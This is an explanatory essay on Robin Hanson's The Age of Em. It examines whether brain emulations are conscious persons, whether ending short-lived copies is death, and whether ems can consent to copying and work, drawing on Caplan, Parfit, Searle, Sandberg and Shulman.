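# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em on the personhood, copying and welfare of brain emulations

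## What is an em, and does Hanson claim that it is a person?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson forecasts a society in which most workers are "ems", short for emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Oxford University Press published the book in 2016 and a longer paperback edition in 2018. Hanson works out what ems' wages, cities, marriages, laws and retirement would probably be like. He says far less about whether an em is a person, though most of the moral questions about the scenario depend on the answer. If an em is only a machine that behaves like someone, working it hard or switching it off harms nobody.

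### From brain to em

Hanson explains the idea by analogy with old software. To run an old program on a new computer, engineers could rewrite it, which requires understanding it. Or they could write an emulator, software that makes the new computer behave like the old one. The program then runs as before, even if nobody knows how it works. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson proposes doing the same with whatever "software" a human brain runs.

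Making an em takes three technologies, none of them good enough yet. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists cheap, fast computers that do many calculations in parallel; scanners that can record a particular brain in fine enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type and connections; and a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Engineers would then combine the scan with the cell models and run the result. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the original brain. Once connected to artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the em should respond as the original person would have in the same situation.

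The em would also remember having been that person. The scan has to capture whatever physical traces store a person's memories, so the em's last memory is of the moments before the scan. Hanson remarks that somebody would have to convince it that it is the emulation. The memory is good evidence that the copying worked, but no evidence on whether the em is the same person as the original, because any accurate copy would have the memory whether or not it was the same person.

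Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to edit them. An owner can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but can otherwise make only a few small adjustments. This matters morally because the owner can't simply remove whatever part of an em might mind its situation. When a reader of the economics site Econlib suggested keeping the intellect and removing the self-awareness, Hanson replied that we know of no "self-awareness" part that anyone could remove while leaving the rest of the brain working.

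In Hanson's scenario, anyone with spare hardware and an em's file can make a second em with the same memories, and the two have separate experiences from then on. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a range from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster, so a very slow em costs almost nothing to keep. Because employers can copy the best workers as often as they like, Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies descended from one original human. He also expects wages to fall close to the cost of the hardware. Most ems are created for a short task and end or retire when it is over.

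Hanson thought that ems might arrive within about a century, while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human-level ability. So far, AI that copies no particular brain has instead moved far ahead of brain emulation. The moral claims therefore apply only if ems someday exist. Hanson still presents the scenario, and gave a short talk on it, *The Age of EM* (2026), at a conference in Puerto Rico in February 2026. The host, the Foresight Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, describes the talk as a thought experiment about a future in which emulations are the dominant form of intelligence.

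### Facts, values and a missing argument

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and applies the standard results of one academic field after another to a world that contains them. He also assumes strong competition and little regulation, and describes what would happen if people did the least to prevent it. He does not recommend that world. "It's not my job to make you like it or dislike it," he told Fitch. In June 2016 Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, pressed him to put a value on the em future. Hanson answered that he had presented himself in the book as "an expert on facts, not on values", and Caplan published the exchange on Econlib (2016).

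So some lines that sound like moral judgments are predictions. When Hanson writes that it seems good to most ems to be an em, he is predicting what ems will think of their lives. This cannot show that the lives are good, or even that anyone is living them, because an em reports whatever its original would have reported in its place. If the original was cheerful, the em will call itself happy whether or not it feels anything.

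In his introduction, Hanson sets aside the question of whether ems feel anything. He writes that others who discuss ems usually ask "is it conscious? Is it me?", but he would rather ask what sort of social world ems would live in. In his talk, he calls the questions about consciousness and identity fascinating but says he is going to ignore them. This is reasonable for a forecast of wages and cities, because an employer needs to know what a worker will do, and an em, if the technology works, will do what its original would have done.

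But Hanson also calls ems people, tells his readers that ems are their descendants, and writes of "the ems, who have very human-like experiences". He reassures readers that poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, which would be a comfort only if ems could suffer. Anything that has experiences is conscious in the ordinary sense of the word. In such passages Hanson treats ems as conscious, though he had put that question aside, and he gives no argument for doing so.

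Hanson supports the word "descendants" with a comparison. Two centuries ago, a farmer who heard that industry was coming could have grieved for his farming children, pushed out to the margins, or he could have sent them to the city to become part of the new world. Hanson tells Fitch that people now have the same choice about ems. But the comparison assumes that ems have an inner life, which is in doubt for them in a way it never was for factory workers.

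### The dispute with Caplan

Caplan made a similar complaint in his review of the book on Econlib, writing that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". He reads the whole book as resting on an extreme version of the view that ems are just as human as you or me. He argues that an author with no opinion on whether ems are conscious would have divided the book evenly between ems and biological humans. In a shorter assessment on Econlib (2016), he estimates that biological humans get about 2% of the book.

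Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that these were "complaints about language and emphasis". He said that he was applying the human sciences to ems on every page, and that the book would have been unreadable if he had replaced "people" each time with a phrase about machines that act like humans and a philosophical disclaimer. He said he emphasized ems because very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving both equal space would have made the book very short.

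In his rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan focused on Hanson's emphasis rather than his language. By Hanson's own account, biological humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. Caplan asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of politics and religion. He explains Hanson's silence on these questions by saying that Hanson thinks biological humans unworthy of his interest once trillions of ems exist, which makes sense if ems are conscious but not otherwise.

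The page count is weaker evidence than Caplan takes it to be. A writer might give ems more pages than rich retirees because ems do nearly all the work in this world and no social scientist had described them before. One of Caplan's readers, Lawrence D'Anna, saw nothing wrong at all, reasoning that Hanson was a materialist who started from materialism and worked out some implications. That is probably the fairest description of the book, but it concedes most of Caplan's point, since a reader who does not start from materialism can accept every forecast about what ems will do and still reject the word "people". Caplan had better evidence in the remark about human-like experiences, but he quotes it in his review only to argue about whether humans would be "marginalized".

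A year later, Hanson and Caplan tried to turn part of their dispute into a bet. Caplan had already predicted, on Econlib (2016), that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals and more like characters in a videogame. Hanson pointed to a ten-year-old survey in which people rated the minds of thirteen characters, including a robot, a fetus and God. A factor the researchers called Experience, which covers capacities such as pain and pleasure, explained 88% of the variance in the ratings. The robot scored close to zero on it, below a dead body. Hanson thought this was because the robot seemed to lack pain, pleasure and personality, and that ems would soon win people over because they would be more articulate and expressive than most humans. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that an extended survey would show that people regard such human-like machines as creatures to avoid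 hurting.

Caplan declined on Econlib (2017), partly because survey answers predict little about conduct: most people who speak up for vegetarianism still eat meat. He proposed to bet instead that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job. A few days later, he offered up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on Experience, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Econlib, 2017). Hanson disliked that bet. All of these bets concern how people will see and treat ems, and people can be wrong about who suffers, so no outcome would show whether ems feel anything.

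### Eight protons

Hanson stated his own view most bluntly in June 2016, in the exchange about the value of the em future. On a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), he gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 to reaching it and then losing all biological humans a year later. Caplan was appalled that anyone could treat human extinction as a minor loss. Hanson answered in the comments on Econlib that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future as a whole has huge value. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to those who reserve consciousness and moral value for creatures "made of many atoms whose nuclei have exactly eight protons", which he called a bizarrely numerological moral theory. Atoms with eight protons are oxygen, which accounts for most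 of the weight of a human body.

The ratings express Hanson's values, as he was careful to say, and the book's economics doesn't depend on them, but they do make his personal view clear. On his scale, losing every biological human would subtract a thirtieth of what humanity gains by reaching the em stage. Nobody who thought that ems and their successors were machines with no inner life would choose those numbers.

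The remark about protons works against someone who grants that an em has everything that matters in a mind but denies it moral standing because of what it is made of. That person would have to explain why the material matters. But Caplan had asked a different question in his short assessment on Econlib a few days earlier: "why would mere simulations be conscious, anyway?"

The philosopher John Searle gave that doubt its best-known form. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) he argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. He considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, which is close to an em. He imagined a man reproducing those firings by opening and closing valves in a matching network of water pipes, and held that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.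 In his view, the simulation reproduces the order in which the neurons fire but leaves out whatever it is about neurons that causes understanding. Hanson's reply does not answer this argument, because Searle gave oxygen no special role and allowed that a machine made of quite different materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

Peter Gerdes, another commenter on Caplan's post, offered a better reply to Searle. He asked what would be lost by swapping brain cells for silicon chips that perform the same function. If surgeons replaced the cells one at a time and the patient never behaved any differently, it would be hard to say when experience stopped. But Gerdes stipulated that the chips must match the cells in generating experience as well as in their inputs and outputs, and Searle disputes that a chip running a simulation can generate experience.

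Hanson was more careful some years later, when the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggested that consciousness might depend on the specific hardware of neurons, perhaps on the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* Hanson agreed that an em would feel compelled to believe itself conscious while everyone else stayed unsure, and that nobody can imagine what data would settle the matter. He added that whether ems really feel "seems irrelevant to whether they can function in society". Employers, teachers and armies already manage without knowing whether anyone's beliefs and motives are real. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that ems could hold down jobs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether it is wrong to hurt one. Hanson's agreement that nobody can tell whether ems are conscious is also hard to reconcile with his mockery of such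 doubts as numerology in 2016.

### Acting without an answer

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had started from that uncertainty two years before Hanson's book came out. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Because he says only "could", he does not have to prove that an emulated mouse feels pain. By his principle, anyone who thinks it cruel to pinch a live mouse's tail should not pinch a simulated one either. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* also quotes him as saying that the same cruel impulse is present in both cases, a reason that would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing.

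Sandberg's rule is a safer guide to treating ems than Hanson's confidence or Caplan's. If people follow Sandberg and ems feel nothing, they will have wasted some resources. If people follow Caplan and ems do feel, trillions of beings may suffer without anyone counting it. However, the rule doesn't support Hanson's 4.9. Caution is a reason to be kind to ems in case they feel, but it is also a reason not to let them replace humanity in case they don't.

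Sandberg's rule is also demanding. He pointed out that if ethics forbids pulling the plug on a human patient, it forbids pulling the plug on the matching emulation, and that researchers might end up supporting a large number of emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. According to Gizmodo, he also asked whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with the society around it. Hanson's ems mostly exist for a single task, and those who retire usually do so at slow speeds because that costs less. If an em has the same claim to go on living as the human it came from, Sandberg's rule would forbid a large part of that economy. Sandberg also raised the separate question of whether an em has the same claim when thousands of nearly identical copies carry on. *Can software suffer?* (2014), his publisher's summary of the paper, lists as an open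 question what happens if we "kill" one version of an emulation and leave others running.

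## Does an em die when a short-lived copy is ended?

In Hanson's forecast, ems stop some versions of themselves every working day and leave others running. In the morning, a rested em makes a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a spur. The spur starts with the same plans for the evening as the em that made it. It works on a task for an hour or so, hands over the result, and then either stops for good or retires to a slower speed. The em that made it carries on with the day and never remembers what the spur did.

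### Why spurs do most of the work

Hanson expects spurs to do most em work because they cut its cost by a factor of two or three. Ems inherit the human need for sleep and rest, and their hardware costs money while they rest. If an em works 12 hours a day, its employer pays for two hours of hardware for each hour of work. If it works 8 hours a day, the employer pays for three. A spur starts out rested and runs only while it works, so the employer pays for just one.

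In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) quotes Hanson's reason for expecting many spurs to last about an hour. People lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1% per minute of rest, so an hour's work calls for a break of about six minutes, which a spur can skip by ending at that point. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon em who sleeps for one full night. The hospital saves the surgeon's rested state and runs a copy until it tires. Once the copy finishes its current operation, the hospital deletes it and starts the saved state again for the next patient, so the surgeon never needs another night's sleep.

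The hospital's surgeon gets no better at operating, because every operation begins from the same saved state. Nobody knows how to edit an em, so nobody can transfer a spur's new memories into the original. In his talk, Hanson points out that people also get annoyed with someone who has forgotten what they told him. He therefore expects ems to copy whole teams, whose members then work together and end or retire together.

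### A party nobody remembers

Hanson's central claim is that ems will regard a short-task copy that ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember", and will not regard its ending as "death". This comes from his summary of a chapter on how em lives end, which includes sections called "Ways To End" and "Defining Death".

Long before *The Age of Em*, Hanson (1994) imagined in *If Uploads Come First* a copy that runs out of money and faces eviction from its brain and body. He thought many people would refuse to make such a copy because they dread that kind of death. Others would find it little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences after the copying. He expected evolution to favor the second group.

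In his talks, Hanson compares ending a short-lived copy to forgetting, and one of his slides is titled "Is Forgetting 'Death'?" Suppose that at the start of a party you take a drug that will keep you from ever remembering it. Toward the end of the evening, you could think of yourself as a new creature, born when the party began and about to die, or you could think that tomorrow you will still be you, with an evening missing. A copy that an em has sent to stand in line at the motor vehicle office could take either view. Hanson predicts that it will take the second, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because a competitive world selects for ems who think that way.

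This prediction is believable because, as Alexander notes, it requires only that some people already think this way. Those people will volunteer for short-term copying and outcompete everyone else. But for the same reason, the attitude is not evidence about death, since competition would make it common among ems whether or not their endings were deaths.

Surviving ems are also poor witnesses to what ending is like, because they remember only the lives of copies that continued. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. Hanson says the plumber is misremembering, because the memories are an unrepresentative sample of what happened.

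Hanson has also argued that anyone who accepts forgetting a party should accept ending a spur. In "Is Forgotten Party Death?", a blog post from April 2016, he described a case between the two. An em goes into storage while a copy spends the evening somewhere far away. The copy then ends, and the stored em wakes up. You could say that one person traveled, had a party and forgot it, or that the original slept while a spur lived and ended. If both descriptions fit the same events, it seems arbitrary to be horrified by only one of them.

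This argument is a good one when applied to ems. An em's mind is a state of hardware, so a perfect amnesia drug for an em would have to restore the state from before the party. Deleting the partygoer and starting an archive copy (a stored record of the em's mind) does that. It is also hard to see why a spur should care whether its original spent the hour in storage or running.

Someone could instead conclude that resetting a whole mind is a death, and that human amnesia seems harmless only because it is never so complete. A person who forgets a party may still wake up with a new dislike of one of the guests, but a spur leaves no such trace in the em that carries on. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described this kind of trace in a patient who could not remember him from one meeting to the next, but who refused to shake his hand after he had once pricked her with a hidden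 pin.

### Parfit's sleeping pill and his replica on Mars

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for about an hour but erases all memory of the second half. During that half-hour, the person is on what Parfit called a psychological branch line. He remembers his past, but nobody will remember what he is thinking now. If he solves a problem, he can't simply decide to act on the solution later. He has to write himself a letter, as he would to somebody else. A spur similarly passes on what it has done by filing a report before it stops.

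The pill weakens the most obvious objection to Hanson, that somebody wakes up after the party but nobody continues from the spur's last moment. Nobody continues from the pill-taker's last moment either, since the man who wakes up continues from half an hour earlier. His brain does last through the night, so a person who thinks the pill harmless and the spur's ending a death probably thinks that the brain makes the difference. This view is reasonable for a human but awkward for an em, because the scanner destroyed its original brain. An em that held this view would have to conclude that it is not the person it remembers being. It could attach the same importance to its current hardware instead, but ems change hardware to travel or to run at a different speed.

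Parfit's Branch-Line Case is closer to a spur, because both copies are awake at once. A machine scans Parfit on Earth without destroying him and builds a replica on Mars. The scan damages his heart, so he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Most people think the man on Earth faces an ordinary death and the replica is at best a consolation. Parfit thought the man's prospects were about as good as ordinary survival.

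Parfit's reason was that Relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, quotes his definition of this relation as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. No such chain leads forward from the dying man to the replica, because nothing he thinks after the scan reaches Mars. One could trace his mind back to the scan and then forward to the replica, but Parfit did not let a chain change direction in time. He argued instead that an overlap of a few days between the two lives is too short to matter much.

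Many philosophers reject this view. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman adds that the survey asked only about "descendants". A spur and the em that outlives it are more like siblings, since both descend from the em that existed that morning. Someone could expect to survive the teletransporter, which leaves only one successor, and still think the spur dies.

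Even Parfit, who could accept his conclusion when he reflected on it, expected never to lose the contrary intuition completely. That is a problem for Hanson's comparison, because the spur has to face the end, not the em that made the plan in the morning. In his talk, Hanson replies only that competition will select for spurs who don't mind, which doesn't help a spur who does.

### An hour apart or forty years

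Parfit's argument depends on the overlap being short. He imagined an old man about to die whose replica has been living a separate life for forty years. He agreed that being survived by such a replica is not nearly as good as ordinary survival, though still better than ordinary death. He thought the man would lose little if the replica had split off ten days or ten minutes before the man's death.

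By this standard a one-hour spur loses little, but Hanson's scenario also includes spurs that last a full workday and teams that stay together until their members end or retire. Hanson does not say in either his 1994 article or his talk how far a copy can diverge before the comparison with a forgotten party no longer applies.

What a spur learns during its hour matters too. Hanson imagines a president who wants to invade another country but can't reveal why. A doubtful citizen and the president each make a spur, and both spurs go into a sealed "safe", where the president's spur explains the secret reasons. The citizen's spur can then report only a yes or no on whether the reasons persuaded it. That spur may have learned the most important thing any version of this citizen will ever know, and the arrangement depends on nobody outside learning it. The comparison with a drunken evening seems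 weaker here than for a spur that spends its hour waiting in line.

### Retiring spurs instead of ending them

For anyone who still thinks ending a spur is a death, Hanson suggests letting it retire instead. A spur that retires at 1% of its working speed costs about 1% as much to run, so retiring one spur is cheap. But an em that made 100 spurs a day and retired them all would have 36,500 retirees after a year, and running them at 1% speed would cost about as much as running 365 full-speed workers.

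Retired spurs would have to run far more slowly than working ems. At a millionth of working speed, all 36,500 together would cost less than a twentieth as much to run as one worker. However, Hanson's typical working em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so a retiree at a millionth of that speed would experience only about nine hours in a calendar year. Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two, so each retiree would gain less than a day of experience unless whatever comes next keeps it running.

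Hanson warns that instability in em civilization limits how long slow retirees can expect to live. Alexander imagines an em with $10 in savings when a year at normal speed costs $100. If the savings earn 1% interest, the em can run forever at a thousandth of normal speed, experiencing one week every twenty years. Alexander predicts that somebody will bomb the data center within a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes.

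Storing a spur's final state would be even cheaper, because a stored mind uses no processing time. Hanson thinks ems can afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, so saving one more at the end of a spur's hour should not be difficult. Someone could later restart the spur from that copy. But an employer who already has a rested copy of the same worker would rarely have a reason to, and a spur that is never restarted is no better off than one that is deleted.

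### A hundred spurs a day

Suppose an em makes 100 one-hour spurs every day, ends them all, and does no other work itself. The hardware runs for 124 hours a day, 24 for the em and 100 for its spurs. Ems that lived through whole days would need 200 hours of hardware time to do the same 100 hours of work if they worked 12 hours a day, or 300 if they worked 8.

If each ending is a death, this one em causes 36,500 deaths a year. About 1,700 such ems would cause roughly 170,000 deaths a day, as many as now occur among all humans on Earth. The em saves between 76 and 176 hours of hardware time a day, or between 45 minutes and an hour and three quarters per death. Nobody would think that a good enough reason to kill a person. Unless the spur's earlier agreement makes a difference, someone who counts each ending as a death should want ems to do their own work and live through their own evenings,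 even if labor then costs two or three times as much.

If ending the short-lived copies only means that an em forgets some hours, nobody has died, though the em's life is very strange. One em has lived 124 hours in a day and will remember 24 of them. Over a career of a century, about as long as Hanson expects an em to stay competitive, it would forget more than 400 years of work.

Even on the forgetting view, the hours a spur lives through still matter. A dentist who drills without anesthetic and then gives the patient a drug that erases the memory has still hurt the patient. Likewise, an employer who makes the spurs miserable causes 100 hours of misery a day, even though nobody remembers it by evening.

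Parfit's view leads to a third count of 100 small losses a day, which seems the most plausible for spurs this short. Each loss the em causes is whatever a spur learned, decided or came to care about during its hour. The losses grow as the spurs run longer, but there is no particular hour at which a loss becomes a death.

### Dying for the group

An em might also believe that being ended is death and accept it anyway. Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

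Shulman expected such superorganisms to be very productive. They could save a worker at its peak, copy it for each short task and delete the copy right after. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. They could also try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. And they could delete copies before their values drifted from the group's. He argued that even a modest advantage of this kind would let superorganisms outbid more self-concerned ems for the hardware that both need to exist.

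Shulman thought the members could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might share Parfit's view of survival. Others might be like a soldier willing to die for her country, perhaps even a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. An outsider could not tell from the ems' calm which of them thought they were dying.

Shulman also warned that such calm could be dangerous. In his example, one country could destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who fear for their own lives would regard that as a disaster, but he wrote that for a superorganism that could soon replace its members, it would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. Hanson disagrees about war, predicting that ems would fear its destruction even though they need not fear death.

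In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman that a group relying on brief copies of one central em would innovate much less, because there may be no easy way to merge what copies learn in different jobs into a single mind. He also thought that most of the gains Shulman described need no special devotion, since property rights, contracts and trade can secure them cheaply. An em could agree to terms before its creation, including that its "life will end when it can no longer pay to live". Unlike the comparison with forgetting a party, this describes the end of a life, which the em's advance agreement is supposed to make acceptable.

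## Do ems consent to being copied and put to work?

An advance agreement can excuse what happens to an em only if someone with the right to agree did so freely. In Hanson's scenario, that person could be the human who is first scanned, the em that later makes a copy, or the new copy that wakes up with a job to do. All three share early memories, but each gives up something different.

### The first volunteers

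Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the original brain, so the person scanned gives up both brain and body. In his summer 2016 blog post *The Future of Slavery*, he predicts that the first ems will come from high-income volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. People with so much to lose would presumably volunteer only if they expected decent treatment.

Caplan doubted in a public debate that many people would accept biological death so that a simulation of them could go around in their place. The columnist Lenore Skenazy (2016) reports in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* that Hanson replied that the idea might become attractive "once lots of other people are doing it" and everyone can see ems talking and acting like people. This explains later volunteers better than the first ones, who would have no earlier ems to observe.

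Hanson expects the scanners to turn soon afterward to "the most promising young children", because young minds learn better, and he expects these scans to be destructive too. A child can't give informed consent to an operation that destroys its brain, so the parents would have to decide. Parents who believed their child would wake up as an em might see the scan as a kind of emigration, but anyone who didn't believe this would think they were having a healthy child killed.

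### Copy vetoes and mind theft

Hanson is much less definite about later copies. He writes that many legal regimes could govern the making of ems, and that his other forecasts depend mainly on people usually making ems to fill jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. Under some regimes, an em could veto copies of itself. Hanson predicts that ems with a veto will feel a stronger ownership of their existence, but this leaves open whether ems will have one.

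Hanson expects some ems to let anyone copy and run them, but most to fear mind theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, extract its secrets or profit from its expensive training. He predicts that mind theft will inspire great moral outrage and charity efforts. Ems that feel this outrage must care what happens to a copy whose experiences they will never remember. They would have the same reason to care how their own spurs spend the working day.

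### Does the copy have to keep the original's promise?

Suppose an em agrees to make ten copies that will each spend a year checking contracts, while the original takes on a more interesting project. Each copy wakes up remembering that it agreed to this a moment ago. It knew then that ten of the eleven ems with that memory would end up checking contracts, and nobody tricked it. Its consent looks about as good as that of someone who enters a lottery for an unpleasant duty and loses.

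An em's promise that its copy will work can't justify forcing the copy to continue if it changes its mind. If the copy is the same person as the em that agreed, it is like an employee who has signed a contract, and courts generally let employees quit, even if they owe damages. If the copy is a different person, the original em made the promise on someone else's behalf, like a parent who promises a child to a factory.

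Quitting is riskier for an em than for a human, because an em without income can't pay for the hardware it runs on. Hanson says that poor ems can run slower while remaining free. The same option could protect a copy that refuses its job, at very little cost to the employer.

How long ago the em agreed also matters, since a copy that has worked for twenty subjective years may have little in common with the em that gave consent. Scott Alexander describes a surgeon em that agreed once and has operated thousands of times, restarted from an archived copy for each patient. If the hospital has since changed the terms, each new copy remembers agreeing only to the old terms.

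### One willing mind

Copying makes consent very easy to obtain, because an employer who finds one em willing to do a job can fill a million positions with its copies. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the job is tolerable than the agreement of a million humans, who are different people and had other options.

If an em turned down an offer, an employer with an archive copy could also delete the em, restart it from before the conversation and try a different pitch, repeating this until a version agreed. That version would not know about the earlier refusals. A veto over new copies would not prevent this unless it also covered restarts.

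Matt Cederholm, a reader of one of Caplan's posts, suggested solving the moral problem by copying people who enjoy servitude. This would solve part of it, because offering work to someone who loves it does not wrong them. Employers would also have to find this taste in a real human, since they could not edit it into an em. But they would have to rely on the em's word that it was happy to serve, and an em that feared its owner would also say it was happy.

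Hanson concedes that the same reasoning applies to slavery. If slavery is legal, copies of even one productive enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. He therefore argues that the supply of willing or unwilling workers hardly matters compared with which arrangement gets the most work done.

### Suicide and the archive copy

Hanson predicts that ems will usually have a right to suicide. For an em that can't leave its job, suicide would be the last way to refuse the work, but frequent archive copies weaken this right. If an em ended itself at noon, its employer could start a copy saved at 11:55, or one from that morning, before whatever made the em want to stop, and the restarted em would not know that it had already refused.

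The right would still protect an em from having to endure more than it is willing to, because the em could stop at any moment. An employer who restarted it would get only the work it did before stopping again. Threats of torture would lose much of their force. But an em that wants no more of its life to happen also needs control over its archive copies. That could put it in conflict with its clan, because an archive copy made before the em's troubles began may also be the one its relatives descend from.

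### Caplan's case for docile slaves

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, but he expects most of them to be slaves. He and Hanson argued about this from June to October 2016. In his review of the book, Caplan (2016) asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who would serve them without complaint. He also asked why they wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson had argued in the book that employers almost never use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor motivator in advanced industrial jobs. Caplan's simpler explanation was that employers don't use pain because free workers would quit.

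Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he saw no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, though he had been careful not to claim that they wouldn't be. He wrote that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labor, and that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, who are not working to avoid torture. He thought ems would still be recognizably human, though they might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers and work longer hours. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

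On Econlib, Caplan answered that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He argued that terror works on those who aren't, even for complex tasks. His example was the Soviet nuclear program, whose top scientists worked under threat of death and quickly built Stalin a bomb. He agreed that Soviet and Nazi labor camps were unproductive, but said their main aim was to crush enemies.

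The nuclear scientists are weaker evidence than Caplan suggests. They had detailed intelligence about the American design, which saved them time, and the state gave the leading scientists cars, country houses and prizes when the bomb worked. Fear may have made them work harder, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of the stolen plans and the rewards.

Caplan's argument about information is better. Slave owners usually don't know how much a slave can do, so a high quota leads to a lot of useless punishment. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of the workforce. But an owner of ems could run a few dozen copies of one em under life-or-death incentives and learn what that mind can achieve. Every later copy would then face a quota that the owner knew it could meet.

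Hanson's scenario makes this possible, since a thousand spurs may start from the same state and do similar jobs. It would work less well where results are hard to judge, because a manager who can't tell a good legal strategy from a mediocre one gains little by collecting thirty of them.

### The five-page audit

Hanson thought most of his forecasts would hold even if Caplan was right about docility. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked Caplan to judge the forecasts by standard academic theory and rank him against tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan (2016) ranked him at the 99th percentile or higher for the number of forecasts and at the 20th for accuracy. Caplan wrote that everything depends on whom people choose to copy, and that if they copy robot-like people and treat them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong.

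Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. He disputed Hanson's prediction that ems would group themselves into clans, objecting that robot-like ems would simply belong to their owners' teams. He also disputed the prediction that humans would come to hold only a small fraction of all wealth, writing, "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." He concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

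In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson tallied Caplan's verdicts on 23 passages. He set aside four, including two that he thought Caplan had misread, and found that Caplan accepted seven of the other 19. That left 12 disagreements, or 63%, though Hanson did not concede that he was wrong on any of them. He said six of the 12 came from the idea that ems are robot-like, and that without it Caplan would score him only 31% wrong.

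Hanson attributed two more of the disagreements to Caplan's belief that ems will always remain slaves, so eight of the 12 depend on whether ems are docile or enslaved. Hanson had proposed the test because he thought docility mattered little to his book, but it matters a good deal on these pages. It would matter less in the chapters on cooling pipes and communication delays, which Caplan left out.

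### Four ways to control a worker

Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson summarized what he found in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which people have divided up in four main ways:

- Under full control, the owner holds all the rights and uses threats of pain to force specific actions, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton.
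- Under mixed control, workers decide many details themselves, rarely suffer pain and keep some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs.
- Under debt, workers must pay off a loan but mostly choose their own jobs and homes.
- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates, often on credit.

Hanson writes that full control seems to be the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other arrangements don't seem strongly objectionable when people choose them freely. He expects full control to be inefficient in most em jobs, which are complex and easy to sabotage. Slavery would add little to the other arrangements because it hurts motivation, so "debt should be good enough". He grants that pain plausibly made plantation slaves produce more, and that full control would probably be more efficient in some em jobs.

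Hanson also argues from history that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, and about 0.3% of the world's people today. The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected his figure for the South in a 2016 blog post, *Robin Hanson on Slavery*. Slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Southern states and as much as 57% in South Carolina. A market economy with a profitable crop can therefore enslave most of its people, which makes Caplan's forecast look less outlandish.

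Bradley Hansen also corrected Robin Hanson's claim that the story of sex between owners and slaves was overrated, because white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. He pointed out that when Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% said their father was white. Robin Hanson had also seemed to equate indentured servitude with slavery, and Bradley Hansen knew of no historian who does.

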